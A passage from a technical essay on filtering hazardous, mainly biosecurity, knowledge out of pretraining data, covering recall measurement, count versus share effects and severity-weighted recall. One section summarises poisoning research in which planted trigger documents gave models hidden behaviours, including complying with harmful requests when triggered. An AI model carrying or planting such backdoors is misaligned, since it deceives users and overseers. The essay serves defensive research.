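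This protection weakens considerably if the same documents contain all the facts. Suppose the 100 documents stating each fact are the same 100 detailed guides. One surviving guide then supplies every fact, so the chance that all the facts survive rises from 0.01% to 63%. Protection also weakens when there are several ways to reach the same result. If a capability needs five facts, each stated in 100 documents, all five survive 10% of the time. With ten separate ways to reach that result, each needing its own five facts, at least one way survives 66% of the time.

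The argument also fails when the user can look up what the model lacks. If the user has a 90% chance of finding each missing fact elsewhere, then for 20 facts with 100 documents each, the chance of having them all rises from 0.01% to 47%. The user still has to know which facts are missing and recognise correct answers, so the filter may delay a novice more than an expert.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test of 19 questions that each required two drug facts from a collection of 500. A model answered none of them unaided, 32% with all 500 facts in its prompt, and 79% with a system that retrieved the relevant ones. The sample is tiny, but the result fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filtered models could answer biology questions when the prompt supplied the necessary passage. The conjunction argument is therefore strongest for facts that are rare in the corpus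 and hard to find outside it.

### Counting survivors for each fact

A developer could measure fact recall directly by starting from the facts instead of the documents:

1. Ask experts to list the facts that a hazardous capability requires, or equivalent facts in proxy knowledge, and the different names and phrasings for each.
2. Search the original corpus and the kept corpus for documents that state each fact.
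3. Have experts check a sample of the matches, then estimate how many statements of each fact existed before filtering and how many survived.

Searching the kept documents for facts on an expert-written list avoids the main difficulty of random sampling, in which a developer may label 148,000 kept documents to find a handful of hazardous ones. If the developer searched for 300 facts drawn at random from a longer list and found none of them, fact recall (the share of listed facts that no longer appear in the kept documents) would be at least 99% with 95% confidence, assuming that the search missed nothing. The result would provide little evidence about hazards that the experts left off the list.

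The quality of the search matters a great deal. Gottesman and colleagues compared ways of finding every passage about a given person, place or thing. With exact, case-sensitive matching of official names, precision fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. Adding other names and ignoring capital letters to find more passages lowered precision to 27%, because a name like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. Their own method, which uses software to work out which meaning is intended, kept precision above 97% and found more correct passages for 66–80% of the subjects.

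That accuracy takes a lot of computation. Processing 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At the same rate, the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about six days on 1,000 of those processors. Kandpal and colleagues processed 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on one ordinary machine with 128 processor cores, but their counts were much less precise. A developer could run a quick search first and then the accurate one on its results, but the second search could not find statements that the first had missed. Neither search should rely on the filter's own blocklist, because it could then miss the same statements as the filter.

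Many hazardous facts are steps or conditions that can't be reduced to a pair of names. Finding them would require searching by meaning and having a language model or an expert confirm that each passage states the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that knowledge can survive in paraphrases and equivalent descriptions after the direct statements are removed, so the search has to cover these too.

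Search errors matter most when few statements of a fact survive. If the search has an 80% chance of finding each surviving statement, a fact with one survivor has a 20% chance of appearing to have none. With five survivors, the chance is only 0.03%, unless all five use wording that the search can't detect. The developer could estimate how often the search misses statements by adding test passages, which state known facts in varied wording, to a copy of the corpus and checking how many it finds.

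Counting the statements of each fact before and after filtering would also show whether the survivors cluster by topic. If the filter removed about 98% of the statements of nearly every fact, it would not be missing any topic on the list, although it could still be missing one format, such as forum posts, for every fact. Recording the source of each surviving statement would show whether it was. If the filter removed every statement of most facts but almost none for a few others, the developer would know which topics it misses and could add labelled examples of them. Publishing the list itself would be hazardous, but the developer could release the number of facts with no surviving statements, with one to nine, with ten to 99 and with 100 or more. Grouping the facts by capability would show whether any capability still had all its component facts.

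## Whether the number or the share of surviving documents matters

How often the training text must state a fact before a model learns it may depend on how much other text the model trains on. What could be called the count hypothesis holds that a model's hazardous knowledge depends on how many hazardous documents survive the filter, whatever the size of the corpus. Under the share hypothesis, it depends on the elusion rate, which is the fraction of surviving documents that are hazardous, so adding harmless text would reduce it.

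The difference matters when a developer moves to a larger corpus. Suppose the corpus in the running example grows tenfold, to 4 billion documents.

| Corpus | Surviving documents | Elusion rate | If counts matter | If shares matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 | 0.002% | | |
| Tenfold, same leakage rate | 80,000 | 0.002% | Model learns more | No change |
| Tenfold, same survivors | 8,000 | 0.0002% | No change | Model learns less |

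Crawling more web pages of the same kind would keep the leakage rate roughly constant but multiply the number of surviving hazardous documents. Adding code or mathematics would leave that number about the same. If the number matters, a developer who crawls ten times as many pages has to raise recall from 98% to 99.8% to keep it at 8,000, whereas 98% works as well as before if the share matters.

### Planted documents

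The best evidence that the number of documents matters comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

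One experiment used 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make the model respond to a trigger. Half of the models, including all the largest ones, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. Among these, the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger worked at every size with 250 planted documents but didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

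In this comparison, larger models may have learned more from each document, which would offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore varied the amount of clean text for models of a fixed size. They trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount, with similar results. They also continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding documents that taught it to switch from English to German. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had been trained on. In a third test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

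However, a trigger is unusually easy to learn. It is a distinctive phrase, so the model sees little other text that continues it differently, and any gibberish counts as a correct response. Every planted document also repeats the same association, whereas 250 documents on a technical subject might state most of its many separate facts only once or twice.

The model also has to be able to use those facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on varied restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence could often give an approximately correct answer, but did worse when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others. Learning a skill can also take many examples. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, models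 with 163 million parameters failed to learn a comparison task from small amounts of task data but learned it from large amounts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. That fits the idea that a model can learn a narrow behaviour from few documents. But the corpus is full of general science, which can help a model make sense of hazardous documents in a way it can't for planted ones. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

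### Shares too small to learn from

Experiments on how models learn facts suggest that the share of surviving documents matters more than the number. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with educational web pages, trained models on the mixture and asked the models to complete sentences about the people.

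A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from them when they made up 25% of the text or less. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share but reached 80% at a 40% share.

Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero, which suggests that the count isn't all that matters. They also found similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in a simple reasoning task that involved calculating the slope of a line between two points.

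Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever reduces prediction errors most for the space it takes up. Storing a rare fact prevents few errors, so the space is better used for general patterns in the web text. Once the fact is frequent enough, storing it prevents more errors than using the space for those patterns. Because all the biographies were equally frequent, they crossed this threshold at about the same point, and accuracy rose suddenly.

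This work builds on experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found in 2024 that a model trained only on such biographies can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, as Gu and colleagues recount. They also found that adding junk text significantly reduces this capacity, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). The rest of the corpus could act as junk text and reduce the model's capacity to store the hazardous facts that survive a filter.

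Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears in the training data, which can be high even when the whole subject is rare. A 410-million-parameter model trained by Gu and colleagues learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they removed a random half and repeated the others more often, accuracy on the full set rose to 37%, about three-quarters of the maximum possible with half the biographies missing. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, each one was again too rare to be learned, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

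Measuring shares in tokens can also be misleading. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. When the summaries equaled 10% of the original biographical tokens, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. A surviving table of hazardous facts could likewise teach a model more than a much longer article.

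### How both findings could be right

Forgetting is one possible explanation. Each statement of a fact may leave a trace in the model that fades as the model trains on other text. If traces last longer than the training run, they add up and the number of documents stating the fact matters. If they fade quickly, only recent statements still contribute, and how many of those there are depends on the share of documents that state the fact.

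In the running example, a fact with four surviving statements appears about once every 100 million documents. If the trace each statement leaves in the model lasts for 200 million documents, about two statements contribute at any time. Growing the corpus tenfold at the same leakage rate would give 40 statements, but they would still be about 100 million documents apart, so only about two would contribute at any time. If traces never faded, all 40 would contribute by the end of training.

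Once the German trigger worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the trigger slowly became less reliable. The speed of this fading depended on how they had arranged the planted documents, but with only three arrangements to compare, they drew no conclusion about why. The fading can't have been very fast in their main experiment, at least for large models, because the 13-billion-parameter models encountered one of the 250 planted documents only about once every billion tokens and still learned the trigger.

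Model size may explain more. Gu and colleagues' theory predicts that larger models can learn rarer facts, because they have space left after storing the most useful patterns. To test this, they trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies with very different frequencies and recorded the lowest frequency that each model could learn:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / (number of parameters)^1.152

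By this formula, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a broadly similar trend in three families of open models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute for frequency.

The number of times a fact must appear in the training text for a model to learn it is the fact's threshold frequency multiplied by the amount of text, so this number depends on whether the text, the model or both have grown.

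| Change | Statements needed for each fact |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much text, same model | 10 times as many |
| Same text, model ten times larger | One-fourteenth as many |
| Text and model both ten times larger | 0.7 times as many |

When the amount of training text grows with the model, as in Souly and colleagues' comparison, the two effects nearly cancel. The formula gives a 37% drop in the number of documents needed as models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could easily have missed a change of that size. Their near-constant count is therefore compatible with a threshold share for any given model.

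This calculation applies a rule measured on biographies to a trigger. It also can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the model stayed the same and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. A model may need to see something a minimum number of times to learn it and at a minimum frequency to keep it. A trigger takes up so little space that the minimum frequency might hardly matter.

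### A direct test with images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) directly separated the effects of number and share, but in models that generate images. They trained the same model for the same number of steps on collections with different numbers of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images.

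| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Cutting the number of unsafe images to an eighth made no significant difference when their share stayed at 1.2%, but raising the share clearly did when the number stayed at 96,000.

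Because all the models trained for equally long, those with smaller collections saw each image more often. The model in the last row saw unsafe images about eight times as often as the one in the second row, so either the number of exposures or the share of unsafe images could explain its result. Friedrich and colleagues checked this by training another model, with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share of unsafe images without longer training added 1.6 percentage points.

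The experiment supports the share hypothesis for images, but that hypothesis may not apply to hazardous knowledge. Even the model trained without unsafe images produced them for 16.6% of prompts, so the unsafe training images mostly affected how often a model did something it could already do. A model trained to imitate its data should reproduce a tendency roughly in proportion to how common it is in the data. A specialised fact is different, because a model that has never encountered it may have no way to produce it.

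### The cost of a few errors

Two studies of text filters measured the effect of letting more unwanted text through. The corpus stayed the same size within each comparison, so the number and share of unwanted documents rose together, and the results can't show which one matters. They do suggest that the effect per document is largest when few get through.

In the label-flipping experiment by Rathi and Radford, the first extra errors did the most damage. Before any flipping, their classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* is the share of labels flipped, the resulting error rate is:

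error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

Flipping 1% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 11.8%. The experiment mixes two kinds of error, because flipping labels both puts medical text back and removes harmless text. The restored medical text probably causes most of the lost effectiveness.

If the same pattern holds for a hazard filter, raising recall from 98% to 99% helps much more than raising it from 70% to 71%, although each step removes the same number of hazardous documents. Friedrich and colleagues' image models showed a similar pattern. Increasing the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2% raised unsafe output by about four percentage points, while increasing it from 5% to 9.6% raised unsafe output by less than one.

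In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had an advantage over Rathi and Radford because they knew the correct label for every document. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed them. With ordinary filtering, which removes only the labelled stories, the model became much better at predicting Spanish after just a few Spanish stories had slipped through.

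The researchers compared filtering with gradient masking, which keeps all the text. They reserved a small part of each layer of the model for Spanish: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units. Training on labelled Spanish stories could change only the reserved part. They also trained the model on labelled English stories with that part switched off. After training, they set the reserved part to zero, which removed most of the model's Spanish. Training on unlabelled Spanish stories could change any part of the model but mainly changed the reserved one, probably because the model had already begun to process Spanish there.

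To measure how much Spanish remained, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and different amounts of Spanish. This let them convert a model's error on Spanish text into an equivalent number of Spanish training tokens. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled (144 million tokens), the model trained with masking had the same error on Spanish text as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

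Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage, but it differs from a filter's leakage rate. In their 64-million-parameter model, the ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. For filtering, the ratio is 100% by definition, because a filtered model trains on the unlabelled tokens as usual. The 100% figure does not measure how much Spanish the model learned from those tokens.

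With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, masking was almost as effective as a perfect filter at keeping the model from learning Spanish. But it also weakened the model's English, which was only about as good as that of an ordinary filtered model 80% of the way through training.

A second experiment used real labels, which contained natural mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Removing only the biology articles suppressed biology less than also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, presumably because those articles contain some biology. Masking suppressed biology more than either filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broader filter. Masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability as a model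 trained without any filter.

These models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their target text is probably much more common than real hazardous text. Gradient masking also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model until the last step, so a developer would have to keep the earlier version secure.

### Larger models

Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters, and cite the poisoning results of Souly and colleagues as evidence. But Souly and colleagues studied planted triggers and did not test documents that a classifier mislabels by accident. Experiments with filtered models have so far been more encouraging.

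Rathi and Radford found that filtering grew more effective as models got larger, up to 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. They measured effectiveness by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, it would need about 1/30 as much as a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 as much as a model trained with token removal.

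Glarou and Jaggi also filtered medical documents, and their results look flatter. The table's error column shows how much filtering raised a model's prediction error on correct answers to medical questions. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers the filtered model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Increase in error from filtering | Tokens needed to catch up |
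|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 130,000 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 120,000 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 120,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 100,000 |

The effect on error neither grew nor shrank consistently as models became nine times larger. This may still be consistent with Rathi and Radford's result, because each further reduction in error takes more computation than the last, so a constant gap in error can correspond to a growing gap in computation.

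The number of tokens needed to catch up was nearly constant, even though the largest model had trained on about nine times as much text as the smallest. This fits the count hypothesis but may not be strong evidence for it, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written. Matching an unfiltered model's factual knowledge may take far more text. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats.

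Gu and colleagues' thresholds suggest how filtering could become more effective as models grow and then less effective, as Rathi and Radford warn it might in much larger models. Suppose 200 documents state a fact and four survive the filter. At some size, a model trained on the unfiltered data can learn the fact from 200 documents, while a model of the same size trained on the filtered data still can't learn it from four. The gap between the two widens as models grow, until they are large enough to learn the fact from four documents.

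A filter with 98% recall makes the average fact 50 times rarer. According to the formula, a model trained on the filtered data then has to be about 30 times larger (50^(1/1.152)) than one trained on the unfiltered data to learn the fact.

| Recall | How much larger the filtered model has to be |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 times |
| 98% | 30 times |
| 99% | 54 times |
| 99.9% | 400 times |

On this view, filtering delays models' learning of hazardous knowledge but does not rule it out, and less of that delay remains with each new generation of larger models. The factors are only as reliable as the exponent, which comes from fairly simple facts.

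No published experiment has tested this at the scale of the most capable models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how much apparently harmless text a model needs to learn dangerous capabilities, and how that amount changes with scale. O'Brien hoped to study scaling laws for filtering in 2026 but does not appear to have published any yet.

### What 8,000 surviving documents could teach

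The 8,000 surviving documents in the running example are 32 times the 250 used to plant a trigger. Their share of the corpus is also about 12 times the share that worked in the 13-billion-parameter models. If hazardous knowledge were as easy to learn as a trigger, the filter would be inadequate whether the number or the share matters.

But the 8,000 documents don't all contain the same information. If each states one fact and they cover 2,000 facts evenly, each fact appears four times. Gu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of whether four is enough for a model to learn a fact. Their 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies that appeared about once every 110 million tokens, and their 410-million-parameter model learned those that appeared once every 320 million. Extrapolating from these frequencies suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens,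 about the amount in the example, would need roughly 25 to 60 statements of each fact.

The table extends the estimate to larger models and corpora, with recall at 98% and prevalence at 0.1% throughout.

| Parameters | Documents in the corpus | Statements needed per fact | Surviving statements per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 400 million | 25–60 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 4 billion | 250–600 | 40 |
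| 70 billion | 4 billion | 18–42 | 40 |
| 700 billion | 40 billion | 12–30 | 400 |

Growing the corpus alone changes nothing for the 7-billion-parameter model, as the share hypothesis predicts. When the model grows too, the number of statements it needs to learn from changes little, but the number that survive the filter multiplies, so a filter that was adequate becomes useless. A developer who scaled up both could not rely on a fixed recall even if the share mattered rather than the number, because larger models can learn from a smaller share.

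Prevalence might not stay constant, since a developer who already has most of the published work on a subject can't find a hundred times more. The estimate also assumes that technical facts are as easy to learn as biographical details, and that a formula fitted to small models holds for very large ones. Real facts probably don't have such sharp thresholds. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible in mixed collections. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, a model with 176 billion parameters could answer about a quarter of the quiz questions that had only around ten relevant documents.

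O'Brien and colleagues' experiment provides a check at one corpus size. If their blocklist caught 3.9 million proxy documents with 98% recall, about 80,000 survived in a corpus about as large as the one in the example. The model trained on that corpus scored 29.9% on the proxy knowledge questions, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. Its margin over guessing was about a third of the unfiltered model's, and some of that margin may have come from general biology knowledge. If recall was below 98%, more than 80,000 proxy documents survived and had only this limited effect.

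Even with an average of four statements per fact, some facts could appear often enough for a model to learn them. If half of the 8,000 survivors were spread evenly across 40 of the 2,000 facts, each of those 40 would have at least 100 statements. By the estimate above, that would be enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to learn them all.

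## Filters that miss the most dangerous documents

Recall counts every hazardous document equally, so a filter can have high recall and still miss many of the documents that could do the most harm. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, set their filter to remove 99% of the medical documents in a test set, at a precision of 45%. The recall would be the same whether the missed 1% were advanced clinical papers or pages that mention a cold remedy.

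Severity-weighted recall takes the difference into account by counting each hazardous document according to its severity weight:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of the hazardous documents removed / total weight of all hazardous documents

Suppose a corpus contains 9,900 ordinary hazardous documents, each with a weight of 1, and 100 severe ones, each with a weight of 1,000. The filter catches 99.5% of the ordinary documents and 60% of the severe ones.

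| | Documents | Documents removed | Total weight | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 9,850 | 9,900 | 9,850 |
| Severe | 100 | 60 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,910 | 109,900 | 69,850 |

Ordinary recall is 99.1%, and severity-weighted recall is 63.6%. The filter misses only about 90 documents, but 40 of them are severe. Catching all the missed ordinary documents would raise severity-weighted recall by less than 0.05 percentage points, while catching one more severe document would raise it by almost one point.

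The 60% figure is an assumption. None of the three studies of filtered language models reports recall separately for the more dangerous documents, so there is no public evidence on whether real filters have this weakness.

### Why severe documents might be harder to catch

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and researchers mostly have examples that are safe to publish. A classifier trained on these has to extrapolate to documents more dangerous than any it has seen. O'Brien and colleagues call the papers they used a "fairly harmless proxy" and expect that assembling genuinely hazardous text would take expertise that is much harder to find. Even the proxy was expensive, as its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and test questions.

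People who hold the most dangerous examples also have good reason not to share them. Even the proxy papers are available only to registered users. A test set built from the same sources as the training set also lacks these examples, so its recall figure doesn't measure how well the filter catches them. Keeping severe documents off the web means there are fewer for a filter to catch, but researchers also have fewer examples to train it on.

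Severe documents may have little effect on the classifier even when the training set includes some, because training reduces the average loss over all examples. Suppose 1% of the 67,517 hazardous documents that O'Brien and colleagues trained on were severe. Those 675 documents would be 0.34% of the training set. If the classifier scored them 0.5 instead of 0.99, the average loss would rise by only about 0.002, so training would do little to correct the mistake. A developer could multiply the loss on severe documents by their severity weight, but the classifier might then memorise those few hundred documents instead of learning what they have in common.

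The classifier also measures a document's subject matter, not how useful it would be to an attacker. A news report about an outbreak is on topic but probably useless to an attacker. Biosecurity rules based on lists of pathogens have a similar problem. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier criticism that such lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous", and recommends assessing what an AI model can do instead of which pathogens it deals with.

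Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap in their own work. They wanted to remove text that improves a model's medical ability, but trained their classifier to find text that contains medical knowledge. Some text may improve that ability without containing much medical knowledge. They point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Their filter still worked well, which suggests that subject matter is a good guide on average. It may be a poor guide to a few unusually influential passages, which their experiments did not test separately.

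Severe documents could also be easier to catch than ordinary ones. A detailed technical document probably contains more specialised vocabulary than a passing mention, so both a blocklist and a classifier might be more likely to flag it. If the filter in the example caught 98% of the ordinary documents and 99.9% of the severe ones, severity-weighted recall would be 99.7%, higher than the ordinary recall of 98.0%. Nobody has published measurements that show which case is more realistic.

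### Where the weights could come from

Experts could sort a sample of hazardous documents into tiers and give each tier a weight. Sorting is easier than assigning a number to every document. A possible starting point is a proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, which divides data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), defines the levels by what an AI system could learn from the data.

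| Level | What an AI system could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below (the vast majority of biological data) | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited users only |
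| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening beforehand |

More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues describe that endorsement more cautiously, as support for data controls, so it may not cover the details of the levels.

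The levels would need a lot of adapting for a hazard filter. They cover laboratory data such as genetic sequences and test results, while a language model's corpus is mostly prose. Bloomfield and colleagues also designed them for new data that is not yet public, whereas a filter deals with text already on the web. And the levels give only an order, so they don't indicate whether a BDL-4 document is twice or a thousand times as harmful as a BDL-3 document.

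Even the order of the levels is largely untested. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of training. This supports ranking viral data above other biological data, but doesn't show that the upper levels are in the right order. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data on how viruses behave is especially important for dangerous capabilities, but note that several models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. They write that the levels would need revision if models can generalise that well from sequences. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts question whether excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

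The definitions also leave room for disagreement. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for having scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define their own levels. They call the levels preliminary and want an expert board to turn them into objective rules, for example by listing the virus families and amounts of data that belong at each level.

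Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has a longer history of grading documents. Many tests of search systems treat documents as either relevant or irrelevant, which can hide how well a system finds the most relevant ones. In *Using graded relevance assessments in IR evaluation*, Kekäläinen and Järvelin (2002) proposed calculating recall separately for each grade of relevance, or using a generalised recall that includes the grades directly, much like severity-weighted recall. *Rethinking How to Extend Average Precision to Graded Relevance* (2014) developed measures for users who care mostly about a few highly relevant documents. This work provides formulas but no weights for hazardous text, because there is no way to ask how much harm a document would do that compares to asking people using a search engine how much more a very relevant page is worth to them.

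Influence methods might measure harm more directly. They estimate how much a model's performance on a chosen task depends on a given piece of training text. In principle, a passage that greatly improves a model's answers to questions about a hazard should get a high influence estimate, whatever its subject. Rathi and Radford suggested filtering by estimated influence instead of by topic, but did not test the idea.

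Estimating each document's influence on a model would be difficult to do well. The developer needs a model that already has the capability, or a harmless substitute for that capability, and questions that measure it. Duplicates also complicate the estimates. If 100 documents state a fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each could appear unimportant even though the model learned the fact from them. Estimating the influence of groups of documents would work better in this case. For now, influence estimates seem more useful for checking the experts' tiers than for replacing them. If documents in the top tier had no more influence than those in the bottom tier, the experts would have reason to reconsider their rankings.

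### When experts disagree

Experts are unlikely to agree on the weights. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* finds that existing frameworks vary significantly in which risks and consequences they assess, and that experts in the relevant computer science or biology have not always contributed to them.

The table shows how the example changes with the weight given to each severe document. It also includes an alternative filter that catches 95% of ordinary documents and 90% of severe ones.

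| Weight of a severe document | Severe documents' share of total weight | Original filter | Alternative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 79.7% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 63.6% | 90.5% |

The original filter's result depends heavily on how much weight a severe document gets relative to an ordinary one, but experts can choose between the filters without agreeing closely on that weight. The alternative is better whenever a severe document counts for more than about 15 ordinary ones. Experts who favour weights of 100 and 1,000 would both choose the alternative, while an expert who favours 10 would choose the original.

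Averaging the experts' weights would hide this. The mean of 10, 100 and 1,000 is 370, which mostly reflects the highest weight. Reporting the result for each weight and the point at which the choice changes is more informative.

Disagreement about which documents are severe can matter just as much. Suppose a more cautious panel moves another 100 documents into the severe tier, and the filter catches 99.5% of them, the same rate as for ordinary documents. At a weight of 1,000, severity-weighted recall rises from 63.6% to 80.7%, although the filter still misses the same 40 documents. A broad definition of severity can make a filter look safer. To guard against this, the developer could also report recall for the documents that every expert called severe.

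The weights are guesses, so a percentage calculated from them looks more scientific than it is. A developer could also try several sets of weights and publish the most flattering result. But ordinary recall also relies on a questionable choice of weights. It gives every document a weight of 1, which treats a vague summary and a detailed technical account as equally harmful, and few experts would defend that.

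This reply justifies using unequal weights but doesn't show which weights are right. Publishing the recall for each tier avoids much of the difficulty, because readers can then apply their own weights. The experts would still have to define the tiers, and should do so before anyone runs the filter.

### Measuring recall on severe documents

A developer who sorts documents into tiers can set a separate recall target for each tier, perhaps 95% for ordinary hazardous documents and 99% for severe ones. The original filter would then miss the target for severe documents, however well it did on ordinary ones. The developer could add a second detector for severe documents with a very low threshold, which would probably remove less harmless text than lowering the threshold for the whole filter.

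Testing against such a target takes more severe documents than a typical test set would contain. If 1% of hazardous documents are severe, a random test set of 1,000 hazardous documents has about ten. Catching six of ten is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from 26% to 88%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 69%. Even a filter that misses none would have to be tested on 299 severe documents to show a recall of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

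The developer therefore has to oversample severe documents, including more of them than a random sample would. The same applies when sampling the documents that the filter kept. Suppose 4,000 of the 400,000 hazardous documents in the running example are severe, and the filter misses 1,600 of them. A random sample of 148,000 kept documents would have about a 55% chance of containing none of those 1,600.

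Stratified sampling would also help here. The developer could use a stronger model, or a search based on the experts' own list of topics, to find the kept documents most likely to be severe, then label a much larger share of those than of the rest.

In a seeded test, experts choose severe documents, add them to a copy of the corpus and count how many the filter removes. Because they know which documents they added, they can measure recall on these seeds without searching for rare documents or labelling the rest of the corpus. The developer then deletes the copy so that no model trains on the seeds.

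*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports a similar test on harmless text, using known pages already in the corpus. The researchers tested how well classifiers could select code and mathematics from a sample of 104 million web documents. They counted how many documents each classifier found from hand-checked sites, 30 for code and 42 for mathematics. A simple baseline classifier found only 25.2% of the 330,934 code documents. For mathematics, a baseline could match the best recall, 98.5%, only by selecting nearly half of the sample. A hazard filter with the same weakness would have to remove nearly half the corpus to reach that recall.

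Severe seeds need much stricter security than a list of programming sites. Bloomfield and colleagues describe trusted research environments, in which approved researchers bring their code to protected data and take out only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, in England, does this for health research. A developer could similarly submit a filter to a secure facility that holds the seeds and receive only the number caught in each tier. The facility could restrict access to the seeds according to their severity. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, that applies this principle to biological AI tools.

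The facility should use existing documents where possible, because writing new ones could create the hazard the filter is meant to remove. It should also limit how often a developer can submit a filter, since repeated testing makes a false pass more likely.

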